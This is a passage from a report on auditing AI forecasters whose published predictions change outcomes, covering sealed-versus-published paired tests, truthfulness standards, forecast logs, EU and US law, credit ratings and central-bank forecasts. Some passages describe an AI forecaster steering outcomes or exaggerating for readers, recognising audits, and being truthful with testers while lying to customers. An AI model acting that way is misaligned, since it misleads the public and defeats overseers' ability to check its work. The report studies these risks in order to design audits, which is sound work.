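| Ignores its influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses its influence to be correct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
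| Uses its influence to get the best score | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The test is cheap. If a forecaster's answers to one question typically vary by about five percentage points from run to run, 100 sealed and 100 published answers are enough to detect an average difference of two points. These would cost $1,600 at the $8 that Alexander paid for a forecast. The inspector doesn't need the company's permission, since the test only requires buying forecasts. However, the company's system might add instructions that the inspector can't see.

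It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a forecaster. It is not among the ten checks Paleka and colleagues used, and none of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* involves changing a forecast when people will read it.

The result would sometimes be hard to interpret. With real banks, nobody knows R exactly, so a shift from 0.5 to 0.7 might be an honest estimate of a strong reaction or an exaggeration. With invented banks, the inspector can state R in the question, but this practically tells the predictor to think about its influence, which it might never do unprompted. The wording could also change the answer for unrelated reasons. For example, the predictor may have learned to imitate people who write more cautiously in public. The inspector can measure that effect by asking about the weather, which predictions don't influence.

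A capable predictor might also recognise the test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how convincingly audits of AI systems that write code resembled real use. The average score was 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when the auditor had genuine instructions, tools and code. The more realistic audits did not reveal significantly more cheating, so the less realistic ones had not obviously missed much. For a forecaster, the remedy is to mix the paired questions into ordinary customer traffic. Hubinger and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any such spot check, because a deceptive model could take the chance that nobody is checking a particular answer.

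### What an inspector could certify today

| Method | Access needed | What it could certify | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading internal numbers | The network itself | That some trace of readers' reactions is present | That no such trace exists, or that the forecast depends on it |
| Changing internal numbers | The network itself | That a particular trace affects the forecast | That it is the only one that does |
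| Training a copy | Permission to train | That the forecaster learns to exaggerate for readers unusually fast | Why it does so |
| Written reasoning | The text | What the forecaster wrote about its influence | That this determined the number |
| Consistency checks | Forecasts | That some forecasts contradict one another | That consistent forecasts are free of steering |
| Paired test | Forecasts | How much publication changes the answers to the questions tested | How it would change the answers to other questions |

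Only the methods that compare or alter something can show much about whether influence affects the forecast, and the paired test is the best one to start with. It measures the forecast directly, and outsiders can repeat it. If the test shows a shift, the company has a reason to let someone look inside the model. If it shows none, an inspector could state that publication changed the forecaster's answers by less than two points on average, on a named set of questions. That would be useful to a regulator about to publish the forecaster's figures for similar banks. The result would not rule out steering on a few rare questions where the stakes are highest, and the test would need repeating whenever the company changed the model.

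Researchers will have to test internal inspection on forecasters whose behavior they already know before they can be confident in it. They could train one forecaster to steer, another to report correct public forecasts and a third to ignore its readers, then see whether auditors can tell which is which without being told. Until auditors can do this reliably, an internal inspection that finds no problem is only weak evidence that there is none.

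## Proposals and laws for auditing predictors

Inspecting a predictor's internals is still unreliable, so outsiders depend largely on what its operator records and discloses. Researchers have proposed many kinds of records, and several laws already require some. Most of these records cover how a system reached its answer or whether the answer was true, and very few cover how the answer affected the people who read it.

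### Judging whether a forecast was true

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a detailed standard for AI statements that deliberately leaves out their effects. Under this standard, AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evans and colleagues considered a rule against damaging falsehoods but preferred not to start with one. Proving damage is expensive because it requires tracing causes well beyond the statement itself, and the rule would miss cases where people never realised that a system had deceived them.

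Two kinds of institution could enforce the standard. A certifier would test a system before release, which requires full access to it. An adjudicator would examine challenged statements after release, using recordings of what the system said and the context. To decide whether a false statement was negligent, the adjudicator would compare it with what similar AI systems say in the same situation. Both would be expensive. For example, if a system makes one negligent falsehood in every thousand answers, a certifier has to check thousands of answers to estimate the rate. To limit the expense, Evans and colleagues suggest automated checks for most statements and full investigations by expert panels or juries for a few.

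At the original bank, both correct forecasts would meet the standard. A forecast of 0.99 becomes true once the regulator publishes it, even if the predictor chose that figure to cause the run. The forecast of 0.60 becomes false once published, but if rival systems also ignored their own influence, they would forecast 0.60 too, and the adjudicator would have no grounds for calling it negligent. The standard therefore cannot detect steering, and it could detect a failure to allow for influence only after some systems had learned to allow for it. Evans and colleagues expect the standard to rise as systems improve, so one company's better forecasts could eventually raise it for the others.

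They also suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change their mind after a day's independent research. A depositor could ask whether the forecaster would have given the same figure if nobody were going to read it. An adjudicator could judge that reply too, though usually on indirect evidence. Asking the forecaster for both a sealed and a published version of the same forecast would provide some of that evidence.

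A developer could defeat certification by releasing a different system from the one it submitted, or by building one that is truthful with testers but lies to customers. Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship. Forecasts would be an obvious target, because a government that disliked a forecast of recession could press the evaluators to rule it negligent, and nobody could prove the ruling wrong until the forecast period ended.

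### Records of forecasts, reasons and versions

A dated log of forecasts is the simplest record to keep. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on preparing for advanced AI, describes software that would collect a person's or organisation's public statements, date them, and compare the predictions with what happened. Readers would see a reliability rating for each topic. Assessing one person's record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the software checked and how carefully. People could game the rating by making only dull, safe claims or deleting old ones, so Forethought proposes also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes statements. Whoever ran the software would have to expect lawsuits.

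An AI company can cheat by running its forecaster on thousands of questions and publishing only the successes. A log prevents this only if the company deposits every forecast with an outsider before anyone knows the outcome. Even an honest log shows which forecasts came true but not why. It would be useful evidence of whether the forecasts influenced the outcomes if it also recorded when the company released each forecast and who could read it.

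Another of Forethought's designs, provenance tracing, would follow each claim back through its sources and detect circular citations, in which sources support one another with no independent evidence. The same search could reveal when an AI forecaster cites a market price that its own earlier forecast had moved. A dated trace would show that a forecast published on Monday might have influenced a price cited on Friday, but it would not show by how much.

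Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose a fuller audit trail. On request, an AI system would report its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. A user or auditor could check the evidence against its sources. The stated reasoning is harder to check, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, because it may not be what produced the answer. The list of conditions is the most useful part for auditing a prediction's influence. An auditor could require the list to include readers' reactions to the prediction. A forecaster giving the bank a 0.60 chance of failure would then have to add that the figure stops being correct once depositors see it.

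The same researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, want AI agents to carry signed credentials that identify their developer and model version, and they suggest a public log of major updates. Without version records, nobody can tell whether a past test of a forecaster's influence still applies to the version now on sale. A company could change the instructions or search tools around a model without changing its version number, so the record has to cover the whole system.

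Marchal and colleagues also propose logging each query that one agent sends to another, along with its purpose. The logs would help an investigator estimate how far a forecast had spread. But anyone with access to them could also see what each hedge fund was asking about, and Marchal and colleagues warn that records of identity and authorship could be used for surveillance.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests a law against AI systems making directly contradictory statements to different audiences. Such a law would need care with forecasters whose predictions affect the outcome. A forecaster could honestly tell the regulator in private that an event has a probability of 0.60 and tell the public 0.05, because publishing the forecast changes the probability. The law would work only if each figure came with its condition: 0.60 if the regulator publishes nothing,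 and 0.05 if it publishes 0.05.

The essay also proposes experiments on whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with an AI system. These experiments would measure part of the system's influence, its effect on beliefs, but not its effect on what people do. To guard against capture, the essay proposes that many institutions with different political affiliations verify AI methods, so that most people can find an institution they trust.

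### Statements and tests of influence

Proposals that directly address influence are less developed. For *Responsible forecasting* (2024), Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and academics about how forecasts cause harm. The paper distinguishes harm caused by inaccurate forecasts from harm caused by accurate ones. For example, an accurate recession forecast can speed up the downturn by leading households and firms to cut spending early.

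Rostami-Tabar and colleagues propose ten remedies, including a risk audit and a forecast model card. In the audit, forecasters work out before publication what could go wrong if they publish. The card is a short standard disclosure of the data, assumptions and uncertainty behind a forecast, and it names someone accountable for the forecast. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues also ask how harm would differ depending on whether the forecaster published. A statement of expected influence would have to answer that question, but their description of the model card has no entry for it.

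An entry on a forecast's influence would be easy to add, but it could easily be useless. Evans and colleagues worry that AI systems might surround every statement with caveats that people ignore, as they ignore terms of service, and "This forecast may affect the outcome" would be such a caveat. A useful entry would give numbers, such as an expected fall in the failure rate from 60% to 5%, and their basis. An auditor could then grade the company's estimates of influence as it would other forecasts.

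Grading predictors requires some forecasts that nobody saw, so the operator can withhold a random share. An outside body should make the random draw and keep the sealed copies, because a company that ran the draw itself could withhold only unimportant forecasts or leak the withheld ones to favoured customers. Producing 400 sealed forecasts at $8 each would cost $3,200, but the larger burden may fall on people whom the forecasts would have helped. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues report that delays in publishing Covid forecasts in Australia led to public confusion and poor decisions. Random withholding therefore suits questions where a missing forecast does little harm.

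Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that developers could build several useful tools of this general kind today, and that the main obstacle is now a lack of investment. Companies also have a commercial reason not to disclose their influence. A company that admitted its forecasts moved events would invite lawsuits and worry its customers, while competitors that never measured their influence would have nothing to admit. Few companies are therefore likely to disclose their influence unless customers or the law demand it.

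### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them, and about the "significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing. Information about the logic falls under model transparency, while information about the envisaged consequences is the closest the GDPR comes to influence transparency.

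The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted these rules in two cases about credit scores. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in 2023, a German credit agency had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. The Court considered whether the agency had made a decision or had only supplied a prediction for the lender to use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

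The SCHUFA judgment rejects, at least for credit scores, the defense that a forecaster only predicts and somebody else acts. Whether a credit agency has duties now depends on how much its prediction influences the reader. This doesn't mean the agency has to disclose that influence, and the judgment left open how much it must explain.

The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An expert consulted by a Viennese court said she would need to know her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would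 have received the same value. The expert added that, to let her check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Sending her an algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

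That suggestion concerns the model and leaves out its influence, as an invented example shows.

| Question about a borrower | Answer | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| How would her score have changed if she had lived at her address for longer? | Her predicted chance of default would have been 9% instead of 12% | Model |
| How did her score change what happened to her? | It led to a higher interest rate, which raised her chance of default from 8% to 12% | Influence |

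A lawyer could argue that the higher chance of default is an "envisaged consequence" of scoring her. The argument is reasonable, but neither case was decided on that basis, and a lender might reply that it envisaged only the higher rate. The right also belongs only to the person the decision is about. Depositors who read a forecast about their bank have no such right, because the forecast isn't about them, and the bank has none because the GDPR protects only human beings.

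The CJEU's approach to trade secrets may prove more useful. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is involved. Legislators could apply this existing legal model for confidential inspection to statements of influence, so that a supervisor would see the figures for a fragile bank without their being disclosed to a trader betting on its failure.

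### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavier duties on high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

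Several of the Act's provisions come near to influence without requiring an operator to disclose it.

| Provision | What it requires | How far it reaches influence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | The provider identifies and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Could cover harm that a prediction causes, but does not require an estimate of the prediction's effect |
| Article 12 | The system records events automatically | Preserves evidence that a study of influence could use |
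| Article 13 | The provider tells the deployer about the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Mostly about the model |
| Article 15 | If a system keeps learning in use, the provider limits biased outputs that return as inputs | Covers feedback into the system, not effects on people as such |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, lenders and some others assess in advance who could be harmed and how | Could include influence, but the assessment goes to an authority |
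| Article 86 | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Covers the effect on the decision, not the decision's effect on the outcome |

Article 27 offers the best opportunity to examine how predictions affect outcomes. The Act doesn't require a lender assessing its credit scores to measure how they change defaults. A careful lender would mention that charging risky borrowers more could push some of them into default, but another could write only about unfair refusals. The assessment could be much more useful if the authorities' template had a field for estimating the scores' effect on defaults.

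Article 15 addresses the risk that a system's outputs will return to it as data and bias its later outputs. If a lender's scores helped cause borrowers to default and its model then learned from those defaults, the provider would have to consider whether the loop was biasing the model, but it would not have to tell the borrowers about the scores' effect on them.

The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but not public forecasts of bank failures, recessions or treaties. An ordinary election forecast would probably not be covered either, even if it lowered turnout, because the test is what the system is intended to do.

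### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers of the largest AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. Other covered developers must publish only basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses. As passed, the Act does not require independent audits.

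The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and the model must have caused it in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. A forecast that started a bank run could easily cost a billion dollars, but publishing a forecast is not one of those ways. The Act's duties fall on the companies that develop the largest models, so a firm that builds a forecasting service on someone else's model would usually have none.

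Illinois has regulated AI in employment since January 2026, through an amendment to its Human Rights Act. Employers must tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate against protected groups. The law covers only discriminatory effects. Suppose an employer's system predicts that a worker will soon leave, the employer stops training her, and she leaves as a result. The prediction helped make itself true, but the employer has broken this law only if such treatment discriminates against a protected group. The law does not require employers to investigate whether their predictions are causing people to leave.

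### Disclosure by credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies have been making influential predictions for over a century. A rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. A downgrade raises the borrower's costs, and some contracts let creditors demand cash immediately. On 15 September 2008 the main agencies downgraded the American insurer AIG, which could not meet the demands for collateral that followed. The American government rescued it the next day.

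After the financial crisis, American and European rules required credit rating agencies to disclose their methods, their main assumptions and how often borrowers with each rating had defaulted. This gives investors model transparency and a track record, but not an estimate of how much a downgrade itself adds to the risk of default. Other rules try to limit that effect. Agencies in the EU normally have to publish ratings of governments on Fridays, after markets close, on dates announced in advance. In the United States, Congress told regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to sell after a downgrade.

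*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no sign that the American reforms had made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, apparently to protect their reputations. The reforms also made it easier to sue the agencies, so the study can't show how much disclosure contributed to these changes. Penalties for AI forecasters could create a similar bias. If excessive optimism is penalized more heavily than excessive pessimism, forecasters will lean towards pessimism, and a pessimistic forecast about a fragile bank can be enough to start a run.

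Default rates also cannot show whether an agency had a choice between accurate ratings. Gustavo Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013) modelled borrowers whose ratings affect their interest payments, and found that more than one set of ratings can be accurate. Like the bank, such a borrower might survive with a good rating and default with a bad one. Manso argued that agencies should consider the borrower's survival as well as accuracy. The disclosure rules let investors check the rating that an agency chose, but do not require anyone to tell them whether a better rating would also have been accurate.

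### Central banks' forecasts of their own decisions

Central banks already publish something close to a statement of influence. The central banks of Norway and Sweden forecast their own interest rates and publish inflation forecasts that assume they will set those rates. The Bank of England has long published one forecast based on the interest rates that markets expect and another in which rates stay constant. The difference between the two shows roughly how much effect the Bank thinks the expected change in rates would have.

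The results have been mixed. Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, examined the practice in *Forward Guidance* (2015). Investors sometimes accepted the published path, but in Sweden they at times expected far lower rates than the bank had announced. The financial conditions assumed in the bank's inflation forecast then differed from those borrowers faced. Outsiders could see this mismatch and argue about it only because the bank had published its assumptions along with the forecast.

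Central banks have an advantage over forecasting companies because they control the interest rate on which their forecasts depend and have decades of data on how the economy responds to it. They disclose the expected effect of their decisions, but not of publishing their forecasts. An announcement about future interest rates can move markets within minutes, but the banks do not routinely publish what they think inflation would have been without the announcement.

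A company that forecasts bank failures could adopt the same format and add the missing case, giving its supervisor one estimate that assumes it publishes its forecast and another that assumes it doesn't. None of the GDPR, the AI Act, California's frontier AI law and the Illinois employment law clearly requires this.
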